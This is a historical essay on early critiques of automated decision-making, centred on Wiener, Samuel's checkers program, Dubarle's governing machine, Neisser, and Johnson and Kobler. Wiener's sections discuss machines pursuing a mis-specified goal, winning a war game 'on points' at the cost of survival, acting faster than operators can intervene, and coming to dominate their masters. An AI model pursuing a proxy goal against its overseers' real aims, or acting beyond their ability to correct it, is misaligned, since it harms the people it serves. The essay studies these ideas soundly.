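# Early Critiques of Automated Decision-Making as Narrowly Utilitarian

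## The objection and the machines it was aimed at

Mathematicians, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists began to criticize automated decision-making as narrowly utilitarian in the late 1940s, when electronic computers were new. Their arguments differed in detail, but all held that a machine chooses between actions by scoring them with a rule that includes only what its designers thought to put there. People facing the same choice care about many other things, some of which they could not list if asked. The machine will therefore maximize the few things in its rule and disregard the others.

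An objective function is the rule a machine uses to score possible actions so it can pick the highest-scoring one. The score may be an amount of money in a business program, and it is usually a number estimating which side is ahead in a game-playing program.

Set out in full, the objection has five steps.

1. A machine acts on the objective and the factors that its designers write into it.
2. It cannot form new concepts, and it cannot question the objective.
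3. Human ends are many, and people leave part of them unstated.
4. The machine therefore maximises what its designers wrote down and drops the rest.
5. It should therefore not decide human matters unaided.

This argument is a composite, since most critics argued for some of its steps and took the others for granted. One step, that human ends are many and partly unstated, is a claim about people, so no advance in computing can overturn it. The step from "it drops the rest" to "it should not decide unaided" also assumes that a person in the loop would notice what the machine had left out and would not do worse in other ways.

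Even some computer enthusiasts accepted the conclusion. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider looked forward to a close partnership in which people would set the goals and determine the criteria while machines did the routine work. The fifth step was therefore not an unusual demand in 1960. People disputed the reason for it, which depends on two expressions that each have two meanings.

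### "Utilitarian" and "abstract reasoning"

Utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total good for everyone affected. Many critics of computers used "utilitarian" more loosely, to mean concerned only with measurable usefulness or efficiency.

The two senses can conflict. A program that plans bus routes to burn the least fuel is utilitarian in the loose sense, but a follower of Bentham would object that it leaves out the loss to old people who must now walk a mile to the stop. An opponent of the moral theory would object to adding up the good of different people to decide what to do to them, even if the total left nothing out.

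"Machines cannot reason abstractly" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that a machine cannot generalise, that is, form a concept from some cases and apply it to a new one. It may also mean that a machine cannot ask what its goal is for and whether to keep it.

Researchers in the early 1960s disagreed about whether machines could generalise. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), a survey of the field for *Fortune* magazine, cited a paper by John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT. The two disagreed about almost everything, but they agreed that the most controversial subject in their field was whether a machine could ever imitate the human ability to form concepts and generalise. Some of their colleagues thought it impossible and others thought the solution was close.

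Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to the question of goals. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) arranged a chess player's judgements in levels, from tactics at the bottom, through strategy and the general considerations that should settle the strategy, to how much past experience still bears on those considerations. Machines with a fixed policy worked at the lowest level, and engineers were beginning to build machines one level up, whose policy improves with learning. Wiener saw no level at which machines had to stop, though he expected that for a long time the brain would do better at some level. All of his levels concern how to win, so they leave out the question of whether the player should want to win.

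Critics may mean that machines cannot generalise, or that they cannot question their goals. Better machines would overcome the first limitation, but a machine could generalise well and still pursue whatever goal it started with.

### How Samuel's checkers program chose a move

Arthur Samuel's checkers program illustrates both points, and Wiener and Burck each used it as an example. Samuel, who worked at IBM, had a first version running in 1952 and showed a learning version on television in February 1956. He described the method in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959).

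No machine could play checkers by working through every line to the end. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10^40, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. Samuel's program instead looks a few moves ahead, listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It normally goes at least three moves deep, and deeper along lines where a capture is pending, up to a limit of twenty. It then estimates the value of the position at the end of each line by measuring certain features of the board, multiplying each measurement by a number that represents the feature's importance, and adding the products.

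It then works backwards, taking the highest-scoring branch on the machine's turns and assuming the opponent will take the lowest-scoring branch on theirs. Samuel called this procedure "minimax".

A small position makes the arithmetic plain. The position and the weights are invented, and simpler than Samuel's own. Suppose the program scores a board on three features, each of them the machine's figure minus the opponent's. Piece credit gives 2 for an ordinary man and 3 for a king (a man that has reached the far side), which is the ratio Samuel used. Mobility counts the squares a side can move to. Centre counts the central squares it holds. The objective function is:

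score = 10 × piece credit + 2 × mobility + 4 × centre

The machine can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Piece credit | Mobility | Centre | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 0 | +3 | +2 | 14 |
| A | A2 (opponent gains a king) | −1 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| B | B1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | B2 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 8 |

Move A can lead to the best board in the table, which scores 14, but the opponent would answer with A2, leaving the machine at −4. The worst outcome after B is 2, so the program plays B.

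The weights also determine which trades the program will make. Samuel noted that with kings and men weighted three to two, it will trade three men for two kings, or the reverse, if it gains some positional advantage. Such trades assume what philosophers call commensurability, that goods can all be measured on one scale and traded against each other. The program ignores anything that has no term in the sum, so its weights would stay the same if the opponent were a discouraged child whom a kind player would let win.

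### What the program could learn

Samuel gave the program two ways to improve. One was rote learning, in which it stored the boards it met along with their scores. When a later search reached a stored board, it could use the saved score and so benefit from the depth of the earlier search. With about 53,000 boards on tape, the program became a rather better-than-average novice.

The other way was to adjust the weight given to each feature of the board. Suppose the program scored the board at 8 one move ago, and its look-ahead from the present board now returns 2. The earlier score was 6 points too high, so the features that raised it probably had too much weight and those that lowered it too little. The program keeps a running record of how each feature's contributions to the score correlate with such errors, and uses it to reset the weights. In self-play, one copy, Alpha, changed its weights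 during the game, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. After 28 games in the first series, observers described the program as a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it.

According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work created a false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely neglected the game for over 25 years. Samuel made no such claim. In the second part of *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he replaced the simple weighted sum with a more elaborate scoring table and reported that the program still could not outplay checker masters.

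The program could apply what it had learned from earlier games to positions it had not encountered, which is more than the sceptics in Burck's survey would have predicted. It could not, however, invent its own features. Samuel supplied a list of 38, besides piece advantage, and the program used 16 at a time, moving unhelpful ones to the back of the queue and trying others. He wanted it to generate its own features but reported that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this. He left out some ideas that expert players seemed to use because he could not define them well enough to program them. The list was therefore short partly because of the limits of the people who wrote it, which supports the claim that human aims and concepts are partly unstated even in a game with exact rules.

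Samuel's program could not question its goal. Samuel kept one feature, piece advantage, outside the learning procedure and fixed its sign himself, since it was "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If the experimenter reverses the sign, the program plays "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and learning only makes it better at losing them. In the invented position, if the weight on piece credit changes from +10 to −10, the scores behind A become 14 and 16 while those behind B stay at 2 and 8. The program looks ahead as soundly as before, but it now plays A, the move that opens the way to an enemy king.

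Samuel had a second reason to fix the piece-advantage term. The program tested its scoring by checking whether an early score agreed with a later one. A score that merely counted the squares on the board would pass this test perfectly, because the number of squares never changes, but it would be useless for play. Making the piece-advantage term compulsory ruled out such a score.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor asked whether a program like this makes decisions. In a narrow sense, he wrote, to make a decision is just to arrive at a choice, as when someone picks a card. In a broad sense, it includes finding out the options and weighing them. Samuel's program does both, so Moor treated it as a model case of decision-making. He also separated decisions under clear standards, where anyone can tell afterwards whether the choice was correct,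 from decisions under fuzzy ones, such as which career to follow. The objection has little force against checkers, where the program only has to win, but it does have force against decisions under fuzzy standards.

### Where machines were to decide

Samuel had chosen a game because it removes the complications of "a problem taken from life". The requirements he listed for his method included a definite goal, at least one intermediate measure known to point towards it, and definite, known rules. He remarked that many economically important problems fail the last condition, but he expected such learning schemes to become economical for real problems in time.

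Michael (1962), in *Cybernation*, a report to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, listed computers that analysed share portfolios for brokers, worked out the best mix of crops and livestock for a farm, designed traffic interchanges for cost and flow, and played through war and business games to find the best plan. The US government already had 524 computers in use. Michael also quoted a forecast that operating rules would come to govern middle managers' day-to-day decisions. The engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, in *The Man-Computer Relationship* (1962), cited a military leader who said that a computer was at the heart of every defence system, and a trade association president who said that machines would soon make 80 to 90 percent of executive decisions in American industry. The president's trade was machine accounting, and his prediction is better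 evidence of what people expected at the time than of how companies made decisions.

Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, a history of computing and office work, traces artificial intelligence partly to attempts to automate routine decisions inside large organisations. But not every such program maximised a score. Burck described one by Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT that copied, step by step, how an investment trust officer chose securities, and that predicted his purchases closely in several tests. The objection applies less well to this program than to Samuel's weighted sum, because copying the officer's procedure may carry over considerations he never put into words.

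The critics answered these proposals over some three decades. Johnson and Kobler warned in 1962 against letting mechanised systems act on human systems without human judgement in between. The psychologist Ulric Neisser made an argument about human motives in 1963. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the claims of artificial intelligence in 1965 and again in 1972, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published his case against handing judgement to machines in 1976. Moral philosophers had objected to summing goods before the computer existed. W. D. Ross set out his alternative, a plurality of duties, in 1930. The earliest of the computer's critics was Wiener, who had raised the alarm by 1950 and gave it its best-known form in 1960. Samuel, in comments on Wiener's papers, wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation", but Wiener's version of the objection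 depends least on machines being poor reasoners.

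## Wiener: a machine pursues the purpose it was given, not the one that was meant

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, and on 28 December the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* ran a long article about it by Dominique Dubarle. Dubarle was a Dominican friar and philosopher who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls the article the first account devoted to the new science, and treats its central idea, a machine that governs, as a dystopia that arrived together with computing.

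### Dubarle's governing machine

The French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), starts from machines that already existed or seemed close: one that aims anti-aircraft guns where a plane will probably be, one that plays chess better than an average player, and one that runs a postal cheque office. All of them, Dubarle wrote, collect data and work on a set problem until they reach a solution, which they then carry out if need be. He saw no reason in principle why that problem could not be how to govern a state. A machine could gather figures on production and markets, add what is known of average human psychology, and work out how the situation would probably develop under each measure the government could take.

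Dubarle used John von Neumann's theory of games, the mathematics of contests between players, to get from forecasts to decisions. A governing machine would make the state the best-informed player in every contest and the only coordinator of all the others. Anyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan, and the state would not need to use violence.

Dubarle did not expect this soon, since the rules of human affairs are incomplete and change with time, partly because the players react to each result. He cited the Gallup poll's failure in the American election the month before. He thought only two conditions could make the forecasts stable. Either most players know so little that a few skilled ones can exploit them, perhaps by deliberately dulling their awareness, or they have enough goodwill to hand the decisions to a privileged few. Both might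 lead to deliberate injustice for the sake of what he called the statistical happiness of the masses, in a world "worse than hell for every clear mind".

This complaint is closer to a criticism of utilitarianism as a moral theory than most early criticism of computers was. Dubarle imagined a state that delivers happiness, at least as statistics measure it, and he condemned it for what it does to people in the process. His point about stability also implies that such a state benefits from keeping people ignorant or docile, because its machine predicts well only while they behave predictably.

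### Wiener's answer to Dubarle

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular sequel to *Cybernetics* that he revised in 1954, quoted Dubarle at length but thought the danger came from people. A person or group might use governing machines, which are helpless by themselves, to gain more control over everyone else. Or leaders might rule without the machines, through political techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been conceived mechanically. Wiener did not expect the machine to take control by itself, because he thought it far too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, quotes the passage as an early warning about manipulation.

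In the revised edition Wiener went further, arguing that both sides in the Cold War already had a governing machine of a sort, made up of groups of officials who set policy by applying game theory mechanically. He counted any organisation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" as a machine, even though its parts are flesh and blood. His objection therefore applies well beyond computers. It also makes the usual remedy of having an official check a machine's decisions less reliable, since the official may be following the same narrow rule.

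At this stage Wiener still took some comfort in the machines' limits. He wrote that their great weakness, that they could not yet take account of the vast range of probability in human situations, had so far saved people from being dominated by them. In the same chapter he made another argument that did not depend on this weakness. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and was fascinated by the mechanism but not particularly interested in the music. Such people, he argued, would accept a machine's decisions for their dexterity without asking what principles lay behind them.

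Wiener used two stories to describe two kinds of decision-making machine that people might trust. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father uses a magic charm to wish for a sum of money, and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A machine that cannot learn is like the paw, completely literal-minded. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed jar and frees a djinnee, a spirit that has sworn to kill whoever releases it. A machine that learns is like the djinnee, and will "in no way be obliged to make such decisions as we should have made".

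He also described a safeguard, in which the designer makes some feature of a machine's behaviour a constraint, which learning cannot change, rather than a preference, which it can. If the legal moves of chess were only preferences, a learning machine might turn without notice from a chess player into a machine doing something else. Samuel later followed this advice, in effect, when he kept piece advantage outside his checkers program's learning procedure. Such a constraint keeps the machine to the task the designer specified, but does not help if the designer specified the wrong task.

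### The 1960 paper: originality and levels of policy

The paper in *Science* grew out of a lecture that Wiener gave in Chicago in December 1959. It opens by attacking what he took to be the ordinary person's view of computers, that only what someone has put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. Wiener rejected this view "in its entirety". He argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous.

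Wiener's evidence was Samuel's checkers program, which found tactics that nobody had foreseen even though it worked only from Samuel's list of features. Wiener concluded that the people who make such machines do not have completely effective control over them.

Wiener used Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types to describe how far this could go. Russell had run into paradoxes such as that of the barber who shaves all those, and only those, who do not shave themselves. Such a barber must shave himself if and only if he does not. Russell avoided these paradoxes by sorting classes into levels (classes of things, classes of those classes, and so on) and held that no statement about all levels at once was meaningful. Wiener thought his levels of judgement in chess formed a similar hierarchy, because judgements at each level assess those at the level below.

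In a later book, Wiener gave 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as sample weightings for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. In a position invented for illustration, move P gains one unit of command, while move Q gains one unit of mobility and two pieces. The first weighting scores P at 9 and Q at 12, so the machine plays Q. The second scores P at 10 and Q at 7, so it plays P. A machine of the lowest type uses a single weighting to choose between moves. A machine of the next type also chooses between weightings, by checking which of them goes with winning in past games. At the level above that, the question is which past games still count, since chess theory changes and old games may mislead. Each level has to take in a much longer past than the one below it. Wiener called the search for a policy that is best at all levels futile, because Russell's hierarchy has no top.

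Wiener gave little argument for his forecast that the brain would long stay ahead of the machine at some level. He remarked only that the brain can modify itself into what amounts to a new machine, while the computer relies on accuracy and speed. He declined to predict when machines would play master chess, and only passed on his friends' guess of 10 to 25 years. His analogy with Russell is also loose, because a logician's rule about meaningful statements does not establish anything about brains. The levels do show that human supervision would have to come from a person who judges policies better than the machine. That person can correct the machine only if there is a relevant past to judge by and enough time to judge.

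### The 1960 paper: the wrong purpose at high speed

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would come to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. He noted that they could not learn this from experience, because enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to train on a war game, as staff officers do. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may secure "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival. The machine in this example does not malfunction, and its skill makes the outcome worse, because a less skilled player would not have won the points.

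Wiener allowed that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that a machine could finish its task before anyone had worked out what it was doing, just as a car may hit the wall before the driver reacts. The operator must know when to switch the machine off, as well as being able to do so. Wiener compared an operator who lacks this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

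Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory set to run at maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If, to use invented figures, the factory makes 500,000 bottles a month and the market takes 300,000, an owner who counts the stock every month discovers the mistake at 200,000 unsold bottles, and one who counts it after six months discovers it at 1.2 million. The loss is the monthly surplus multiplied by the delay, and a faster machine increases the surplus without shortening the delay. An ordinary stock count would have saved this owner, because surplus bottles pile up slowly and in plain sight. The example therefore shows the mistaken purpose better than it shows the gap in speed, which the war machine illustrates more strongly.

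Wiener then retold *The Monkey's Paw* and concluded that when two agencies foreign to each other work together, and one has told the other only part of the purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory. If people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

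Wiener's warning is conditional, because disaster requires both an incomplete purpose and an operator who cannot intervene in time. An incomplete purpose is only a nuisance in a slow machine that people can watch and correct, and a fast machine does what people want if its purpose is complete.

Wiener's warning depends very little on machines being poor reasoners. In the five-step argument, he needs the premises that a machine acts on what its designers wrote and that they did not write everything they wanted. He does not need step 2, that the machine cannot form new concepts or question its objective. He denied that machines lack originality, and a machine's ability to question its goal would make little difference to the warning. If it keeps the goal it was given, it is the monkey's paw. If it adopts another, it is the djinnee, and its owner has no more reason to expect the new goal to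 match his own. The warning also doesn't depend on the goal being usefulness or profit. An order to maximise total happiness could go wrong in the same way if its author had left something out of the definition of happiness.

The paper also makes a weaker argument, based on slavery. Wiener wrote that slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He gave the example of a clever Greek slave who ends up managing his Roman master, and suggested that machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more capable. But a slave already has wishes of his own, and Wiener did not show that a machine acquires any by becoming more intelligent.

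### What *God and Golem, Inc.* adds

Four years later, in the year of his death, Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) restated the argument for general readers with one important change. In 1950 he had described machines that could not learn as literal-minded, but he now expected machines that learn to be just as literal-minded. Both the paw and the learning machine grant "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The change makes sense given the checkers program, in which learning altered the weights but not the definition of winning. Wiener wrote that a war machine will pursue victory even if this means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has explicitly included survival in the definition of victory.

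A programmer can add a missing condition only after somebody has noticed the omission. Wiener makes this point in his discussion of "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself rather than exploding. These devices help against dangers that people already understand, but they do little against a danger that nobody has recognised, and the worst dangers "do not bear a label on their face".

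Wiener observed that people usually manage without a complete list of what they want because they find out as they go. They compare each intermediate result with what they expected and turn back if it looks wrong. If nobody can inspect an automatic machine until it has finished, its designer has to foresee every step beforehand. Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over when he found himself heading for a tree. He added that vague or partial ideas of human purpose had done comparatively little harm in the past only because people lacked the technical power to carry them out thoroughly.

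Even a well-chosen purpose can become outdated. Encouraging people to have many children was sensible when infant death rates were high and medicine could do little, but Wiener thought overpopulation had since become the gravest danger to mankind. He concluded that societies must repeatedly reconsider their old "optimization". His fears about overpopulation now look overstated, which tends to support the general point that a machine should not be locked into one generation's aims.

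The book is also more definite about where automation belongs. A learning machine like the checkers player can take over any activity that has a clear, objective test of success. Without such a test, an activity resembles the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the hoops walk about and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so winning means nothing and there is no successful policy to learn. Wiener's main example of a task in between was translation. One machine could translate an English text into Danish and an independent machine could translate it back, to test whether the result is recognisably equivalent to the original. He considered this test necessary but not sufficient, and he did not believe that linguists could write rules complete enough to replace a human judge. He therefore recommended that an expert translator teach the machine and choose among the versions it offers.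 For medical diagnosis, he wanted the machine to pick out signs and the doctor to reach the conclusion, and he predicted that a closed system without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

Wiener justified this division of labour partly by the brain's ability to work with vague, half-defined ideas, which the computers "of the present day" could hardly handle. That reason no longer holds if computers learn to handle them. His monkey's paw warning does not depend on this limitation in the same way. A reader who finds that machines have become good translators therefore has a reason to revise Wiener's advice about translation but not, on that ground alone, his advice about purposes.

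Wiener also suspected that some of the people he called gadget worshippers favoured automatic decisions because they wanted to escape personal responsibility for dangerous choices. They could hand such a choice to a device that seemed objective and whose workings they did not fully understand. He likened them to the organisers of a firing squad who issue a few blank cartridges so that no soldier need know he fired a fatal shot. He admitted that this motive is hard to prove in any particular case.

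### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, who had written the program on which much of Wiener's case rested, answered the 1960 paper in *Science* on 16 September of the same year. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also supplied. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

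Samuel knew that his program could surprise him, so his argument is best read as allowing for surprise. The weights the program used to beat him followed from a learning rule he had written and the games it had played, and anyone with enough patience could have worked them out by hand. If so, the program's originality consisted only of consequences Samuel had not calculated, and it never had a goal he had not given it. The talk of slaves and spirits is then a mistake about what kind of thing a machine is. A clever slave threatens his master because he has ends of his own, but even a very clever machine serves ends that came from outside it. When a machine does harm, the fault lies in its instructions, and the remedy is to correct them.

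This is a good answer to Wiener's examples of the slave and the djinnee. It is also a useful correction for readers who took his paper to mean that computers might rebel. Similar reasoning became common among people who wrote about computers. In 1964, for example, Burck told the readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program fed into it.

Samuel's account, though, exactly describes the disaster at the bottle factory. The owner specified maximum output in advance, and every surplus bottle carries out a subsidiary intention that follows from that instruction. Nothing malfunctions or exercises a will. But what the owner specified differed from what he wanted, and Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance" does not address that difference. Samuel shows that the machine has no purpose except the one people gave it, and Wiener's warning starts from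 that premise.

Wiener and Samuel disagree less than they seem to over "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener called the claim that the designer had built the checkers program's unexpected intelligence into it "true in one sense". But if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no difficulty beating it, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. He regained the upper hand only after further instruction and practice. Similarly, a theorem may follow from axioms that mathematicians accepted long ago, but nobody knows this until someone proves it. Samuel could show that the results follow from the instructions. To answer Wiener, he also needed to show that the person who gives the instructions can see those results in time to change them, and his losses to the program count against that.

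Wiener's argument did not depend on machines having a will of their own, and he had said so before the dispute began. In a 1952 paper on automatic machinery, he wrote that its dangers came not from "an independent will and purpose" but from human stupidities and shortcomings in material form. Samuel quoted this in comments dated 1981 to show how calm Wiener had once been. He attributed that calm to Wiener's belief that computers, being so bulky compared with the brain, would always be severely limited, and he pointed out that later machines had disproved that belief. By Samuel's account, then, the growth in computing power removed one of Wiener's earlier reasons for feeling safe.

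Samuel remained confident for a different reason, the record of computers in use. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and spoke of problems that people ought in justice to delegate to machines. By 1981 he judged that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that the computer had greatly helped human progress. That was a fair verdict on two decades of payrolls, reservations and scientific calculation, where people could check the output and run the job again. It applies less well to Wiener's conditional warning, which concerned machines that act too fast and irrevocably for people to check or redo their work.

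## Neisser, Johnson and Kobler: people have many motives and a program has one

Wiener and Samuel argued over what happens when someone gives a machine the wrong goal. Neither spent long on a more basic difference, that a machine of their day had one goal while a person deciding the same matter usually has several. Two papers in *Science* soon took up this difference. Johnson and Kobler published theirs in November 1962 as an answer to Wiener, whose prediction about war machines they hoped would prove false. Ulric Neisser's *The Imitation of Man by Machine* followed in 1963. Neisser wrote mostly about what machines lack, and Johnson and Kobler mostly about how people behave after a machine gives them an answer.

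Neisser had worked in the field himself. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*, he worked with Selfridge on Pandemonium, a model of how a computer might recognise patterns by running many processes in parallel. He and Selfridge also wrote, in a passage Burck quoted, that a person who picks a pattern out of a confusion of sights or sounds often does not know how he did it, because the basis of the classification is too complex to spell out.

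### Neisser's three differences

Neisser thought that anyone who expected machines to think as people do had misunderstood human thought. He named three characteristics of human thought that no existing or planned program had. Herbert Simon quoted all three in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) and then tried to answer two of them.

The first is growth. Human thinking takes place within a person's development and contributes to it. A nurse who has sat with dying patients thinks about a risky operation differently than she did as a student, and her conclusion will shape how she thinks about the next case. Samuel's checkers program also changed with experience, but only by storing positions and adjusting how it scored them.

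The second is emotion. Human thinking begins in close association with feelings and never entirely loses the connection.

The third is that almost everything people do, including thinking, serves several motives at once, even when they believe they are concentrating on one thing. Simon gave the example of a speaker who is trying to inform an audience but may also want to please or impress them, or to earn their love, and who keeps adjusting to their faces and postures. A computer, by contrast, works only on the problem it has been set.

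Neisser complained that a single-minded machine will miss much of what makes a result good or bad for people. A follower of Bentham could accept all three points and make the same complaint, so Neisser was not attacking utilitarianism as a moral theory. His complaint fits the loose sense of "utilitarian."

### Why another motive is hard to add

Neisser denied that a programmer could simply add the missing motives one by one, as Samuel added features to his scoring rule. Multiplicity of motive, he wrote, is not a "supplementary heuristic that can be readily incorporated into a problem-solving program". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that helps a program find a solution sooner, whereas a new motive changes what counts as a solution.

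Burck connected Neisser's view with research by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, which suggested that motives are arranged in more levels, and more intricately, than psychologists had assumed. Suppose a doctor is writing to a patient about a bad test result. She wants to be accurate, to avoid frightening the patient more than necessary, to get the patient back into the clinic quickly, and to give no grounds for a complaint. She cannot deal with these aims one at a time, because the same wording may help with two and hurt a third. How far accuracy should give way to reassurance depends on the patient. A programmer would have to specify the motives and also when and how far each gives way to the others. Four motives, each either at stake or not, give 16 combinations, and ten give 1,024.

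Burck similarly argued in *Fortune* that if a problem depends on human motivation, someone will have to tell the computer exactly what that motivation is, what to do about it and in what circumstances. Neisser expected programming to become vastly harder as people used machines on such problems, and he doubted that anyone would soon program human drives into a machine. His argument rests on the difficulty of programming, so a good enough programming method would weaken it.

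Burck's version is less demanding than Neisser's. A program might take account of people's motives without having any, just as a travel agent who doesn't enjoy beaches can book a good beach holiday for someone who does. Neisser's reason for wanting more was that people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in unforeseen circumstances, but can count on a computer only in situations its programmer anticipated. For example, a payroll program that withholds wages from anyone who has not signed a time sheet will withhold them from a man in hospital after an accident at work, unless somebody thought of that case. A clerk who has heard about the accident will probably pay him, out of sympathy or fear of a scandal, though neither is in the clerk's instructions.

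### Which decisions suffer

Neisser's warning about automated decisions follows from these differences. If machines really thought as people do, he wrote, there would be "no more reason to fear them than to fear men". But a computer's intelligence does not grow, has no emotional basis and is "shallowly motivated". He thought these defects harmless in technical work, where the criteria for a successful solution are relatively simple, but extremely important in social, business, economic, military, moral and government decisions, where the criteria are "as subtle and as multiply motivated as human thinking itself".

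He drew the line by how people judge the result rather than by how hard the problem is. Calculating the stresses in a bridge may take far more arithmetic than choosing a foster family for a child, but there is a plain test of whether the bridge calculation is right. Few decisions fall wholly on one side, though. An engineer can treat choosing a road's route as a technical problem until he considers who lives along it.

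Neisser's argument depends on his claim that machines lack growth, feeling and a variety of motives. Faster search or a better memory would not answer him, because a machine could reason better without gaining any of these. A machine that did gain them would meet his objection, since his comparison implies that people should then fear it no more than they fear each other. That may be less reassuring than it sounds, because people with a full set of human motives have abused power.

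### Johnson and Kobler on the neat answer

Johnson and Kobler accepted that machines make decisions. In *The Man-Computer Relationship* they treated decision making as the same process everywhere, in which something chooses among the possibilities a field offers. They also insisted that any system containing a computer includes the people who use it, so nobody can judge the machine apart from them.

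Johnson and Kobler distinguished three kinds of automated problem: routine-direct, routine-learning and special. Payroll is routine-direct because the procedure is known in advance. Samuel's checkers program is routine-learning because it improves its own procedure within fixed rules. Special problems are those that people should not treat as routine calculations. Johnson and Kobler wrote that success with routine problems had turned attention to the computer's capacity to reach "apparent or real" solutions to the other kinds.

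In their account, the temptation arose because people were turning to the computer in areas where they could not define their own ability and felt uneasy about their performance. Someone in that position would like a neat, well-structured solution, and feels closer to the right answer with the machine's partial solution than with his own. Computer output also carries an "aura of respectability", which makes it tempting to accept without qualification.

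According to Burck, Johnson and Kobler also believed that people of their time were inclined to escape responsibility and that the computer made this easier. It turns people's inputs into a clean and consistent judgement without hesitation or emotional involvement, and so in effect takes over the responsibility. People may then skip the value judgements and accept a partial result as an accurate solution. Even scientists who find the computer very useful on narrow, well-defined problems may come to assume that it can solve any problem. Johnson and Kobler also shared Wiener's fear that military systems would act too fast for the people nominally in charge.

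Johnson and Kobler's argument depends much less than Neisser's on the weakness of machines. They wrote that the need for caution had little to do with the computer's limited ability and much to do with people's ability to judge realistically when and how to use it. If they were right about the temptation, better machines may make it worse, because people have more reason to stop checking after a long run of good answers.

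Under their proposed rule, nobody should let a mechanised decision system act on human systems "without intervening realistic human processing" until machines can meet the authors' requirements and people can determine more perfectly what they require of the machines. The second condition would remain even if engineers satisfied the first. The word "realistic" matters because an official who has to approve 200 machine decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to sign it but seldom enough to find out what the program ignored.

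Johnson and Kobler called the growing use of computers inevitable and necessary for the progress of society. They wanted research on learning machines to continue, with the problems treated as games whose values expand as people learn more about what matters. They ended with the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's question of whether man might become a sort of parasite on the machines, and hoped people would always be able to answer no.

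### A highway scored on cost and time

Johnson and Kobler gave the routing of a new highway as an example of a special problem treated as routine. In Burck's summary, a computer may plot the route from physical factors alone, and so may overlook the importance of not creating or adding to ugliness. The same mistake is easier to measure if the missing factor is damage to a neighbourhood. The figures here are invented.

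Suppose a program compares three routes. It takes the building cost, including the price of any houses the builders must buy, and adds $5 million for each minute of the journey, assuming that a minute saved is worth that much to drivers over the life of the road. It then picks the route with the lowest total. The last two columns of the table also account for the homes each route would destroy, adding $100,000 per home to cover what a household loses beyond the price of the house, such as its neighbours and a short walk to work.

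| Route | Building cost ($m) | Journey (minutes) | Score | Homes destroyed | Score counting homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the old town | 40 | 10 | 90 | 300 | 120 |
| Beside the railway | 48 | 11 | 103 | 40 | 107 |
| Around the town | 60 | 14 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

On cost and time alone, the road through the old town ranks first by a wide margin. When the homes are also counted, it falls to second, behind the railway route. The result depends on the price put on each home. Below $50,000, the road through the old town still ranks first. Between $50,000 and $675,000 the railway route does, and above that the route around the town does. Leaving the homes out, as the original program did, gives the same ranking as pricing each household's loss at zero.

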